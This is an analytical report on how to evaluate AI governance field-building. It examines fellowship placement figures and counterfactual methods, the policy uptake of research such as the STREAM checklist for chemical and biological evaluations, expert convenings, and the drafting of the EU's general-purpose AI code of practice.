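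According to *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025), 35 of TechCongress's 130 fellows, or 27%, became full-time congressional staff, a much lower share than Horizon reports. One of the latest five advises Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI and export controls, and another works on export controls for the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The two organisations' figures aren't directly comparable, because TechCongress's count leaves out a fellow who moves to the Commerce Department or a think tank, while Horizon's includes anyone working in policy or government. A donor could compare the two if both reported where each alumnus was two years after leaving.

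Placements may also do good during the fellowship itself. TechCongress' *Our Impact* lists work that fellows contributed to, including a Senate hearing with Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, a House report on technology monopolies, and the investigation of a Facebook whistleblower's allegations. It also credits fellows with "driving enactment" of a ban on imports from Xinjiang. The senators would very likely have held a hearing with Altman anyway, but a fellow might have changed the questions they asked. An evaluator could use process tracing to check this, finding out who drafted the questions and what the office had prepared before the fellow arrived.

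### How many people would have come anyway

None of these percentages is an effect, because the programmes choose people who are already heading for the field. Someone who applies to GovAI has usually read about AI governance and wants to work in it, and GovAI then picks the most promising of thousands of such people. Many of them would have found a way in without help. The number of people a fellowship adds to the field is:

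additional people = fellows × (share in the field after the fellowship − share who would have been there without it)

Suppose that 60% of GovAI's 81 fellows, or about 49, are in longer-term governance roles after a year, the same share as earlier alumni. If 30% would have got there without GovAI, the fellowship added 81 × (0.60 − 0.30), or about 24 people. If 50% would have got there anyway, it added 81 × (0.60 − 0.50), or about 8. The 30% and 50% are made up for illustration. With the foreword's count of 74 fellows, the results are about 22 and 7. GovAI would publish the same 60% in every case.

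A fellowship can also help people who would have entered the field anyway by getting them there sooner. In the 50% case, about 40 of the 81 fellows would have ended up in governance regardless. If the fellowship saved each of them six months, it would add 20 years of work, while 8 additional people who each stayed for ten years would add 80. Ryan Kidd of MATS has made a similar argument about his own programme, saying that its main goal is to speed people into AI safety careers and that it deliberately takes the strongest applicants. He thinks that fellows with a better option, such as an immediate job offer, would have taken it. This is reasonable, but someone without a job offer when the programme starts may well have one six months later.

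A programme's effect also depends on whom the employer would have hired instead. Kidd was replying to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an audit of 17 programmes by an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety. Thomas-Walters points out that a placement adds to the field only if the fellow would not otherwise have got there and nobody equally good would have filled the job. Thomas-Walters found almost no evidence on whom employers would otherwise have hired. The closest came from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, which counted 15 headhunting placements where the employer had not otherwise been considering the candidate.

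### What BlueDot and MATS report

The course provider BlueDot Impact has published a modest estimate of its own counterfactual effect. Its *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* follows up the people who took the course that year. Of those who finished, 123 were later working more or less full-time on AI safety, or 37% of the cohort, compared with 18 when the course began. BlueDot estimated that only 20 of the 105 newcomers would not be working on AI safety without the course. It thinks it helped the other 85 find better opportunities or do better work.

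The estimate uses graduates' survey answers from 2024 and the career plans they had written down in 2022. The written plans help because people's memories of what they intended tend to shift towards what they ended up doing. The estimate is still the organisation's judgement of its own course. If the same proportion, 20 in 105, held for GovAI, about 9 of the 49 people in governance roles would be additional, close to the lower figure in the illustration. GovAI's proportion could easily be higher, because a three-month fellowship is much more intensive than an online course. It could also be lower, because GovAI picks a far smaller share of its applicants, and people who can win such a place probably have other options.

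BlueDot's current publicity is much vaguer. BlueDot advertises that it has more than 10,000 alumni and that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course. Thomas-Walters complains that it doesn't define an impactful role, say how many graduates the 25% is based on, or explain its method. A rough check suggests that the complaint is fair. If the 25% applied to all 10,000 alumni, that would be 2,500 people, yet BlueDot says on the same page that "only a few thousand" people are working to make AI go well. Either BlueDot supplied most of the field, or the 25% covers only some graduates, or its definition of an impactful role is generous. BlueDot has raised $71 million and could afford to repeat the 2022 exercise.

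MATS publishes more than most such organisations. Its alumni survey in the third quarter of 2025 got 123 responses. MATS warns that people who are doing well are more likely to reply, so the results are best treated as an upper bound on its impact. An earlier MATS survey had a response rate of 46%, so even if 80% of those who replied had a given outcome, that would guarantee it for only 37% of all alumni. In the 2025 survey, 94% of the 18 respondents from the most recent cohort are classed as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab, meaning one of the companies that build the most capable models. Either these categories overlap heavily or the coding is wrong.

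The survey is more useful on how MATS helped. Respondents most often cited increased research or technical skill (32), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). New skills make a person more useful wherever they work. A stronger CV and a reference may mostly help one candidate beat another for the same job, though employers gain something if references help them choose better.

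Alumni also guess at what would have happened without the programme. In the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, which came from the earlier survey, 10% thought MATS had sped up a publication by more than six months, and another 14% thought it had done so by one to six months. In a result that Kidd cites, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. It would help to know how many said "possibly". Thomas-Walters thinks the most revealing answer is that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, since people that keen are the most likely to have entered the field anyway.

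Comparisons of averages can't reliably detect a programme's biggest successes, so an evaluator should trace these one at a time. Kidd quotes Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of the safety research organisation Apollo Research, who says that Apollo would not exist without MATS. If that is right, one fellow may contribute more than the rest of the cohort combined, and a programme could do very well even if it adds few people to the field on average.

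### Better comparisons

Thomas-Walters looked at 17 programmes, including Horizon, BlueDot and MATS, and found that none had published a comparison group. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, one gave a full cost per outcome, and none had chosen its measures of success before a cohort began. GovAI was not in the audit, but it also gives no comparison group for its 60% figure. The lack of comparison groups is a little strange, since programmes score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details. The table sets out what they could do.

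| Comparison | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Alumni guess what they would have done | Cheap | Memory is unreliable, and satisfied alumni reply more often |
| Fellows against all rejected applicants | Large numbers | The fellows were stronger to begin with |
| Fellows against finalists who missed out | Similar ability and motivation | Interviewers may have spotted a real difference |
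| Last admitted against first rejected | Nearly identical people | Small numbers, and no information about the best fellows |
| Lottery among applicants of equal merit | Chance alone decides who gets in | The programme gives up some control |

Thomas-Walters recommends comparing people who were narrowly admitted with people who were narrowly rejected, a method called regression discontinuity. If a programme admits everyone who scores at least 80 out of 100, applicants who scored 79 and 81 probably differ very little. Suppose 60% of those just above the line are working in AI governance eighteen months later, against 40% of those just below it. The programme probably caused most of that 20-point gap. There is some evidence that score differences near the line are mostly noise. A senior researcher rated the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers, then rated them again later. The average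 rating hardly moved, but individual ratings typically shifted by more than a point on a ten-point scale. The two who did best were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

One cohort would be too small to give a reliable estimate. With 30 people on each side of the cut-off, the 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 25 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from about -5 to 45 points. Pooling ten cohorts would cut the margin to about 8 points. Programmes would therefore have to share data, and would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their scores. MATS has no single cut-off for final offers because each mentor ranks applicants separately, but an evaluator could compare the last applicant to get an offer from each mentor with the first on that mentor's waiting list.

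Rejected applicants may also join other programmes. If someone who narrowly misses GovAI goes to IAPS or Horizon, comparing them with GovAI's fellows measures how much better GovAI is than the next programme. That is useful to a donor choosing between the programmes, but it would understate what fellowships achieve as a group.

Choosing fellows by lottery would give the clearest answer. Kidd objects that AI may match human abilities across the board within a few years, so every cohort matters, and giving the best mentors slightly weaker fellows could be a real loss. Running the lottery only for the last few places, where scores can't separate applicants anyway, seems to meet most of this objection. Kidd also says that Coefficient Giving has done several detailed internal studies of MATS but never published them, so outsiders can't check how good they are.

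Outside AI, Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025) compared fellows with finalists in *Getting Your Foot in the Door*. They followed 2,141 people from four American public-service programmes, including the federal government's Presidential Management Fellows Program. The finalists had reached the last round but had either not received an offer or not found a placement. The researchers used public professional profiles to track jobs for up to ten years before the application and nine years after it, then compared how much each group's employment had changed. For example, if government employment rose by 60 percentage points among fellows and 30 among finalists, the estimated effect would be 30 percentage points.

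They did find an effect of that size in the year after the fellowship, although the 60 and the other 30 here are only illustrative. The gap later shrank but was still statistically significant eight years after the fellowship began. Fellows were no more likely than finalists to be employed. The finalists had gone into other fields, especially education and academia, where they were 12 points more likely than fellows to work.

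Even so, 57% of the finalists who never became fellows also worked in government at some point in the following years. An organisation that reported only what its fellows did would have missed this. The 30-point estimate may also be somewhat too high. Some finalists may have failed to find a placement because they had taken a job they preferred, which would mean they were less keen on government from the start.

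The result applies better to Horizon and TechCongress than to GovAI because those four programmes, like the first two, put people straight into government offices, sometimes with a direct route to a permanent post. If a Horizon placement had the same effect, it would take three or four fellows to get one additional person into government, at a cost of roughly $500,000 in pay and stipends. This estimate doesn't count what the fellows accomplish during the placement, which could easily be the larger benefit.

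### Federal judges and a two-week economics course

Field-builders want to get people into government, and they also hope that people who know more will decide differently. The strongest evidence that training can change decisions comes from American courts. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) studies the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, a two-week course that ran from 1976 to 1998. Business-friendly foundations and corporations paid for it. The judges stayed at a beachside hotel and could bring their families, and their teachers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. By 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended.

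Ash and colleagues compared only judges who attended the course at some point, because judges who like economics might be more inclined to sign up. The course was oversubscribed for about a decade and took judges in the order they applied, so some had to wait for a later session, and the year a judge attended was partly a matter of luck. They measured how each judge's decisions changed after the course, relative to colleagues on the same court in the same year who had gone earlier or would go later. Courts mostly assign cases to judges at random, so the trained judges weren't simply hearing different cases.

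After the two-week course, appeal judges used more economic language in their opinions and voted against federal labour and environmental agencies about 16 or 17 percentage points more often. Trial judges became about 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison.

The sentencing result is surprising because the course didn't emphasise criminal law. Economists of the time argued that harsh punishment deters crime, and judges may have picked this up from the course's general approach, but an economics course could as easily have made them worry about the cost of prisons. The rise was smaller and not statistically significant for drug crimes, which fits the views of teachers like Friedman, who favoured legalising drugs. So the people who ran the course changed sentences in a way they may not have planned. The effect is also hard to call neutral, because although liberal economists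 taught on the course too, one regular instructor recalled that they were given topics where their politics made little difference.

Judges' votes on regulation were already shifting in the three years before they attended the course, so Ash and colleagues can't fully rule out that judges who were becoming more conservative chose that moment to go. The regulation result also disappears when the analysis gives more weight to courts and periods with more cases. Because the comparison group eventually took the course too, the design can measure only short-run effects, and it can't measure how judges who never went would have responded.

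For AI governance, the study is encouraging mainly about courses for people who already hold power. Federal judges serve for life, decide cases every week and have wide discretion, while a seasonal fellow at GovAI is usually years away from any comparable decision and may never make one. GovAI's Policy Program, a part-time remote course of twelve weeks, is a closer parallel. Sixteen people finished it in 2025, and GovAI planned a round for congressional and executive-branch staff in autumn 2026, though even these staff advise the people who make the decisions.

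Ash and colleagues suspect that the judges found economics persuasive partly because it is a rigorous general method, taught by people with academic reputations to protect. Training in AI governance might have a smaller effect because there is much less settled theory to teach, or a larger one because a Senate aide probably knows less about AI than a judge in 1980 knew about markets. Studies of other officials also suggest that training and information make a difference. Ash and colleagues cite an experiment in which Brazilian mayors changed their policies after learning the results of policy research, and a study of American utility regulators who set prices more in line with finance theory after a finance course.

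### Where the route breaks down

There are too few experienced people to supervise newcomers. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety and concluded that this shortage makes employers extremely selective and shuts out promising candidates. AI is making the problem worse by raising the standard people must meet to be worth hiring. The training programmes keep growing, and Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. If the number of junior jobs is more or less fixed, each additional good fellow mostly takes a job that someone else would have had. MATS Research proposes embedding fellows directly in policy work as one remedy.

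Most fellowships train researchers, but the field needs other people as well. A think tank that can't find a competent head of operations or a good fundraiser will struggle to expand however many researchers apply. In response, GovAI announced a trial Applied Track in London for summer 2026, aimed at people with experience in areas such as communications, event planning, fundraising and programme management. Participants would spend three months on a practical project while learning about AI governance. The idea is sensible and inexpensive, because they already have the professional skills and only need to learn the subject.

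Eligibility and location requirements also exclude some able candidates. Horizon requires its fellows to be eligible to work in the United States and willing to live in the Washington area, and many federal jobs are open only to US citizens.

Governments can close the fellowship route altogether. The Presidential Management Fellows Program, one of the four that Linos and colleagues studied, ended in early 2025 under President Trump. Fortune's *Young people say they feel crushed* (2025) describes a semifinalist with a background in public health who was still waiting to hear whether she had got in. Horizon and TechCongress are less exposed because they have private money and several kinds of host, but they still need offices willing to take their fellows and later hire them.

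Other fellows choose to leave government. FedManager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes* covers a study of earlier federal technology fellowships, in which about 20% of fellows became vendors to the government within two years. The study suggests that fellows may have treated the programmes as a career break because they were advertised as a short "tour of duty". It also found that a surprising number of former fellows could not be traced online within a year, which is a problem for evaluations that rely on public profiles.

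AI companies are the main draw for people trained in AI governance. GovAI lists Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the places where its 2025 fellows took up "influential roles in AI governance", and one of its year-long visiting researchers moved to Microsoft. The 60% therefore seems to include people who work for the companies that governments are trying to regulate. Some of them may do more good there than they could in a ministry, for instance by improving a company's safety framework (its published policy on which model capabilities trigger which precautions). Others may work mainly on arguing against new rules. A donor who gave money to help regulators hire competent staff would want to know how many alumni went to companies and how many to government. GovAI could now report this, since it has built its first full database of its alumni's careers.

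## Publishing research for decision-makers

Fellowships put people near decisions, and publications are supposed to give those people and their colleagues something to use. For a paper to be used, researchers must choose a question that a particular official or company will have to answer, publish before the decision, and present the result in a form that busy staff can copy from. Someone on the staff must then find the paper, trust it and get it accepted despite colleagues who prefer something else.

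GovAI's work on American labour statistics is a good example of choosing a timely question. The US government's AI Action Plan told the Department of Labor to improve how it measures AI's effects on workers, and GovAI researchers wrote about how the department could do it. A paper urging the department to take an interest in AI would have come too late. GovAI's piece appeared on the website of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, which probably helped its reception in a Republican administration.

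Organisations usually make a paper usable by writing a policy brief, a few pages that state the decision to be made, set out the options and recommend one, often with draft wording. Ministers and chief executives rarely read the full paper. A junior official reads the brief and pastes a paragraph into a memo, which goes up through lawyers and managers who may never learn where the paragraph came from.

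### STREAM and outside compliance reviews

When AI companies release a model, they usually publish a report on the safety tests they ran. Some of these tests measure whether the model could help somebody make a chemical or biological weapon. The reports often omit basic details, so outsiders can't tell how much a score means. In August 2025, a group from GovAI, the testing organisation METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and Stanford proposed a checklist to fix this, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). The group wants companies to state how many questions a test had, which version of the model took it, whether safeguards were switched on, how human experts score, and what result would prove the company's conclusion wrong. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and they supply a three-page template for companies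 to fill in. If a detail could help an attacker, the company can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

A follow-up paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), gives an example of why an official might want this. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, the same as the earlier o1. OpenAI had used an easier format in which the model picks a single right answer. SecureBio recommends a harder version in which the model must find all the right answers, and when it ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. An official who saw only OpenAI's figures would have missed an improvement in a potentially dangerous skill.

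Reed and colleagues scored three model reports from spring 2025, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, against STREAM's 23 criteria. For 16 of them, at least one report met the criterion fully or partly. None met the other seven, which include giving a sample question and saying what would falsify the company's conclusions. All three reports came out before STREAM, so they provide a baseline but can't show that anyone adopted it. The industry average was probably worse, because Reed and colleagues chose companies that already disclosed more than most.

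There is little public evidence of adoption since then. In a summary of its 2025 research, GovAI describes STREAM as a proposal and names no company that uses it. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI institutes from nine countries and the EU, issued guidance for outside evaluators called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It advises them to record the model version and settings, report uncertainty, and check automated graders against human judgement. STREAM includes all of these too. But the guidance's main sections refer readers to documents from METR, the research organisation RAND and the US standards agency NIST, not to STREAM. Two METR employees helped to write STREAM, so it might have influenced the guidance without being credited. It seems at least as likely that both groups drew on the same older scientific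 practices.

GovAI's other proposal set out how independent reviewers could check whether a company keeps the promises in its safety framework. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit that grades AI companies, later reported in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's framework had commitments to third-party audits, though company frameworks in general sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits". GovAI gave companies feedback on their frameworks during 2025, so it may have influenced Anthropic's commitments. But outside audits are an old idea, and the companies were also rewriting their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. In Collier's terms, the commitments are a straw in the wind. An email in which Anthropic's staff discussed the GovAI proposal would be much better evidence of its influence.

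### Whose documents officials cite

Two papers can't show what usually happens to policy research. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) covers much more, with about 2 million policy documents that more than 200 American think tanks and about 100 government organisations published between 1998 and September 2021. The documents come from Overton, a large database of policy publications, and the study links them to nearly a million citations of scientific work.

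Kim and colleagues first looked at the 81,163 documents that governments cited. Of these, 48,944 contained no reference to a scientific publication and came mostly from other government bodies. The other 32,219 had at least one such reference, and think tanks were their most common source, ahead of government bodies and intergovernmental organisations. Among the documents cited in Congress that had at least one scientific reference, think tanks supplied close to 58%. This is a loose measure of whether a document has a scientific basis, since one footnote in a hundred pages is enough to meet it.

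Governments seldom go straight to the research. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026), which also uses Overton, found that only 4.7% of government documents cite any scholarly work, compared with 20.9% for intergovernmental organisations and 31.0% for think tanks. This is encouraging for organisations like GovAI, whose job is partly to turn research into something officials will read. An academic who publishes only in a journal is probably relying on someone else to do this.

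House committees also tend to favour think tanks that share the majority's politics, but the evidence for the Senate is weaker. Kim and colleagues compared periods of Democratic and Republican control, allowing for subject and for trends over time. In the House, the odds that a committee document cited a left-leaning think tank were about 50% higher under Democrats, and the odds that it cited a right-leaning one were about 20% lower. In the Senate, the odds of citing a left-leaning think tank were about 38% higher under Democrats, but the estimate for right-leaning ones was not statistically significant and was in the opposite direction from the House result. Kim and colleagues' general statement that committees cite ideologically aligned think tanks is therefore too strong for the Senate. Even the House result depends on only three changes of majority. The effects are also relative to a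 low base, since the fit of the House model implies that only about 3% of committee documents cited a left-leaning think tank.

Think tanks also tend to cite their own side. Left-leaning ones cited each other roughly ten times as often as they cited the right, while right-leaning ones cited each other a little over twice as often as they cited the left. The separation grew over two decades, mostly because the left became more inward-looking. It was weaker where both documents cited scientific work, and weaker again where that work was highly cited. This was because both sides turned more to organisations without a clear ideology, such as RAND, rather than to each other.

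Think tanks that use more science also receive more citations from their peers. In Kim and colleagues' model, a think tank whose share of documents with a scientific reference is ten percentage points higher receives about 8% more citations, holding constant its size, age, revenue, location and politics. The association is also positive for a second measure, which gives more weight to citations from well-cited think tanks, but that estimate falls by more than half when the researchers leave out eight unusual organisations. These results don't show that adding references would make a think tank more influential, because good researchers may both read more science and write reports that people want to cite.

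The data also end before most AI policy began, 14 months before ChatGPT came out. AI is not one of the database's 18 subject areas. The partisan pattern may not carry over to AI, given that the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium on state AI laws. The study identifies scientific references by their DOI, a permanent identifier that most AI preprints (papers that authors post before peer review) did not have in 2021. Much of the research that AI policy people read would therefore not have counted as science.

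### What a citation does and doesn't prove

A paper can have influence without being cited. A company could fill in the STREAM template without mentioning STREAM, and an official who pastes in a paragraph from a paper may leave out the source to save space. Kim and colleagues warn that influence also comes through lobbying, the media, private briefings and people changing jobs, none of which their data capture. Field-building organisations put a lot of effort into the last two, so a citation count is likely to understate their influence.

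A citation does not prove influence, since officials also cite papers to defend choices they have already made. Something similar appears to be common in American rule-making, where agencies must invite and consider public comments on proposed rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it did not change the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they had rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that this helps an agency build a legally defensible record while still doing what it wanted.

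In their research on AI, Tran and colleagues extracted the references from 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information, leaving out mass campaigns and comments of less than two pages. For comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. The researchers looked for evidence that companies swamp regulators with technical information and found little in the comments. But companies can also influence policy through lobbying and testimony, which don't require references.

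Preprints accounted for 41.9% of the research citations in these comments, and the share didn't differ reliably between types of commenter. Posting work early therefore doesn't seem to put a centre at much of a disadvantage, at least among commenters. It is less clear how far officials rely on preprints. Tran and colleagues compare their figure with a rise in preprint citations to 40% by 2024 in what they call AI policy documents, but *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (2025), which reports that rise, covers academic articles about AI and policy, not government documents.

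More than half of the 779 commenters in one part of the analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once. Just 38 of them produced 54.8% of the self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society organisations, the largest group. It is normal for experts to cite themselves, since they know their own work best. But a centre that cites itself in comments on ten proposals will appear in the regulatory record at least ten times, so any count of its influence should exclude self-citations. The follow-up paper on STREAM has the same problem, because all three of its authors also wrote STREAM.

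Citations are also slow to appear. In *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025) studied 230,737 papers that intergovernmental organisations such as the World Bank cited between 2015 and 2023. The first citation typically came one to two years after publication, so STREAM could be doing well and still have few official citations before 2027. Only 0.71% of all papers published since 2015 appear in these organisations' documents.

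A paper was much more likely to be cited in policy documents if any co-author already had eight or more such papers, which raised the chance above 10%. When Asatani and colleagues matched papers by influential climate modellers with other papers on nearly the same topics, policy documents cited 50.1% of the first group and 28.1% of the second. They suggest that close relationships with policymakers may explain the gap. But they defined influential scientists by how many policy citations their papers received, so some of the gap follows from the definition. Policy citations are less concentrated in AI and data science, where about 3.5% of scientists account for 30% of the papers that policy documents cite, compared with 0.62% in climate modelling, so a new centre isn't competing with such a small established elite.

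### Do officials act on research?

Experiments can give a better estimate than citations of what would have happened without the research. Hjort, Moreira, Rao and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, mayors and other officials were willing to pay for the results of evaluation studies, and they changed their beliefs when they saw the findings. They valued studies with larger samples more, but didn't distinguish between research from rich and developing countries.

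In the second experiment, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors about research on reminder letters, a simple and effective way to get taxpayers to pay. This raised the probability that a municipality sent such letters by 10 percentage points. This large effect from so little information suggests that some governments fail to adopt good policies just because nobody has told them about the evidence.

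*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities had run with a unit specialising in small changes to official letters and messages. The cities knew the evidence because they had produced it, but they adopted the tested version in only 27% of cases. The strength of the result did little to predict adoption. A better predictor was whether the city already sent the letter before the trial. Cities adopted the new version 67% of the time when the trial had altered an existing letter, and 12% of the time when it had created a new communication. The researchers blame organisational inertia. Staff have to send an existing letter anyway, while a new one needs a budget, someone to send it and a place in the calendar.

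The two results are fairly consistent. Lack of information was part of what held the Brazilian mayors back, and the policy was cheap, so telling them about it was sometimes enough. The American cities already had the information, and whether they acted on it depended on routine. But both studies are about reminder letters, which attract little lobbying. An AI company that learns of a better way to report its dangerous-capability tests may understand it and still not want to publish the results.

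### Which papers to write, and how to check whether anyone uses them

These results suggest that AI governance centres will have more effect with papers that change a document somebody already has to produce. STREAM is one example, because companies write model reports anyway and the template shows them what to add. Outside compliance reviews are more like the new letters, because the company has to find a reviewer, open confidential records and decide what to do if the review goes badly. The evidence from American cities therefore suggests that STREAM would spread faster. So far the public record points, if anything, the other way, since Anthropic has committed itself to audits, while GovAI's annual report names no company that uses STREAM. That could change, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on studies of city mail.

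The results also support giving short briefings to people who haven't heard the evidence. These are most likely to influence officials outside the capitals where AI policy people gather, such as staff in American state legislatures, who probably see fewer of these papers than Senate aides do. In Congress, a centre that wants both parties to listen might work with partners on each side, as GovAI has done on the right, or build a non-partisan reputation like RAND's. Putting a known name on a newcomer's paper also helps.

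A centre that followed this advice too closely, judging every paper by its uptake, would write checklists and comments on live consultations and drop the open-ended work that Dafoe thinks prepares people for questions nobody has asked yet. It could avoid this by saying in advance which papers are meant for immediate use and measuring uptake only for those.

Measuring uptake needn't be expensive. Before a paper comes out, its authors could list the five or six people they expect to use it and what they expect those people to do. Six months later, a colleague could ask each of them what they relied on for the decision and mention the paper only at the end, because nearly everyone will politely say yes if first asked whether it was useful. The centre should also keep the results for papers that nobody used, which would help with the problem of advertising five successes out of sixty projects.

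STREAM allows an even better method, because the checklist itself can be used to measure reporting. Two people from outside GovAI could score each new model report, as Reed and colleagues did for spring 2025, and see whether reporting has improved. Improvement alone wouldn't prove much, since new laws and public criticism also push companies to disclose more. But the first version of STREAM covers only chemical and biological tests, so evaluators could compare those sections with the sections on hacking ability that many reports also include. If the chemical and biological sections went from meeting 8 criteria to 14, while the hacking sections went from 8 to 12 on equivalent questions, the general trend would account for about four of the six extra criteria and STREAM for perhaps two. This would understate STREAM's effect if companies had also used the checklist for hacking tests. The evaluators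 should look hardest at the seven criteria that no report met in 2025. If a company began to state what would falsify its conclusions, in STREAM's order and wording, that would be much stronger evidence of STREAM's influence than another margin of error.

A centre could also copy the Brazilian experiment and choose at random which offices get a briefing first. If 30% of legislators' offices would take some step anyway, such as asking for a particular clause, and a briefing raised this to 40%, the centre would need about 350 offices in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. This is possible in America, which has more than 7,000 state legislators, but impossible with the companies that build the most capable models, because there are only a handful of them.

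## Convening experts and advising officials

As well as writing briefings, field-building organisations bring officials, company staff and researchers together and offer their own people as advisers. Officials can then ask follow-up questions and mention other subjects their office will soon need help with, which they can't do when reading a briefing. The organisations hope that participants will develop a common vocabulary and some trust in each other, and that researchers will learn early what officials are going to need.

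AI companies sort models into risk tiers by level of danger, with stricter precautions for higher tiers. A regulator can't easily compare two companies if one uses "high" for what the other calls "critical". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI, 2025) brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to start on a common standard for these tiers. AIGI reports that the meeting produced a framework for further work, but not yet a complete standard.

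Trust and early notice depend on repeated contact. In *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*, Scott, Crowley and colleagues (2024) trace the gap between research and policy largely to a lack of personal ties between researchers and policymakers, who have different habits and deadlines. Staff of their Research-to-Policy Collaboration ask a congressional office what it is working on before looking for researchers who can help. In a pilot, ten offices made 79 requests for things like briefs, speakers and policy analysis. Requests like these would give a centre a good idea of what to study next.

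### Roundtables, secondments and private comments

In September 2025 GovAI and the British Foreign Policy Group, a think tank, held a roundtable for 10 to 15 experts on Britain's place in international AI. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. One topic was whether Britain could mediate between the United States and China, which an official considering it would probably rather not discuss on the record.

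Public events leave a better record than private meetings but are less frank. In November 2025 GovAI hosted an event evaluating the two years since the first AI Safety Summit. The speakers included the British minister for AI and a senior scientist at Google DeepMind. Anyone can check who spoke, but a minister is unlikely to admit in public what the department doesn't understand.

AIGI also holds closed meetings abroad. It co-hosted a workshop in Shanghai where British, American and Chinese experts discussed early warning signs of disasters caused by AI and how to respond to them. Governments that distrust each other may find it easier to let academics start these discussions.

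GovAI offers secondments to its year-long visiting researchers who want direct experience of policy. Some have worked part-time or full-time at Britain's technology department, and two supported the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit. Secondees do useful work for the host and see drafts and deadlines that outsiders don't. But these ties make GovAI's work harder to evaluate. GovAI ran a survey on risk thresholds with the OECD, and it has said that an OECD report builds on its work on open-source AI. The OECD is more likely to use research by people it knows, so its use of GovAI's work is weaker evidence of quality than a citation from an organisation without such ties.

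Comments on company safety frameworks are the most private form of advice. A reviewer can get a company to fix a vague threshold before publication, while it is still easy to change. Reviewers also learn which precautions companies find expensive, and GovAI has worked with policymakers who are trying to understand the frameworks. GovAI doesn't publish which companies it advised or what they changed, and advising companies raises questions about the adviser's independence.

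### Drafting the EU's code of practice

The drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks) left an unusually full public record. As Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) explain in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, the code spells out binding duties but isn't itself binding.

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) set out the procedure. The Office, which is part of the European Commission, invited developers, other companies, civil society groups, rights-holders and academics to take part, and about 1,000 did. They could join any of four working groups:

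- transparency and copyright
- identifying and assessing systemic risks, the large-scale harms that the most capable models might cause
- reducing those risks, including through cybersecurity
- companies' internal risk management, including how they report serious incidents

Participants commented in online meetings, or in writing within two weeks. Developers also had separate workshops with the drafters. The drafters were thirteen independent experts whom the AI Office appointed as chairs and vice-chairs (Euronews, 2025). Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford, were the two vice-chairs of the group on internal risk management. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired it.

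Chairs and vice-chairs ran the discussions, worked through the comments and wrote the drafts. They had real discretion, because developers and civil society groups often asked for opposite things and the drafters had to choose the wording. But a vice-chair couldn't create new legal duties, and had to agree the text with the chair, the other vice-chair and the other groups. The AI Office oversaw the process and, together with the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged whether the final code was adequate. The Commission could have replaced an inadequate code with its own rules. Developers could also refuse to sign, which gave the largest companies some leverage over the drafters.

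The work was unpaid and took up part of every week for months. GovAI's donors presumably covered Anderljung's time, since he kept his job there. Independent experts took part as individuals, so the code doesn't represent GovAI's position.

| Draft | Published | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| First | 14 November 2024 | Based on answers to a public consultation |
| Second | 19 December 2024 | New structure, first performance indicators, and a split between mandatory and optional risks |
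| Third | 11 March 2025 | Simpler structure, softer copyright duties, and illegal discrimination moved to the optional risks |
| Final | 10 July 2025 | 40 measures on transparency, copyright, and safety and security |

The drafters received 354 written comments on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). They published the second draft five weeks after the first, so they can't have spent long on each comment. The final text came out ten weeks after the legal deadline.

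There is better evidence of influence by companies than by GovAI. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, describes lobby papers in which Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, that large-scale illegal discrimination should become an optional risk. The third draft made that change. It also replaced a duty to check the copyright status of other people's datasets with "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them.

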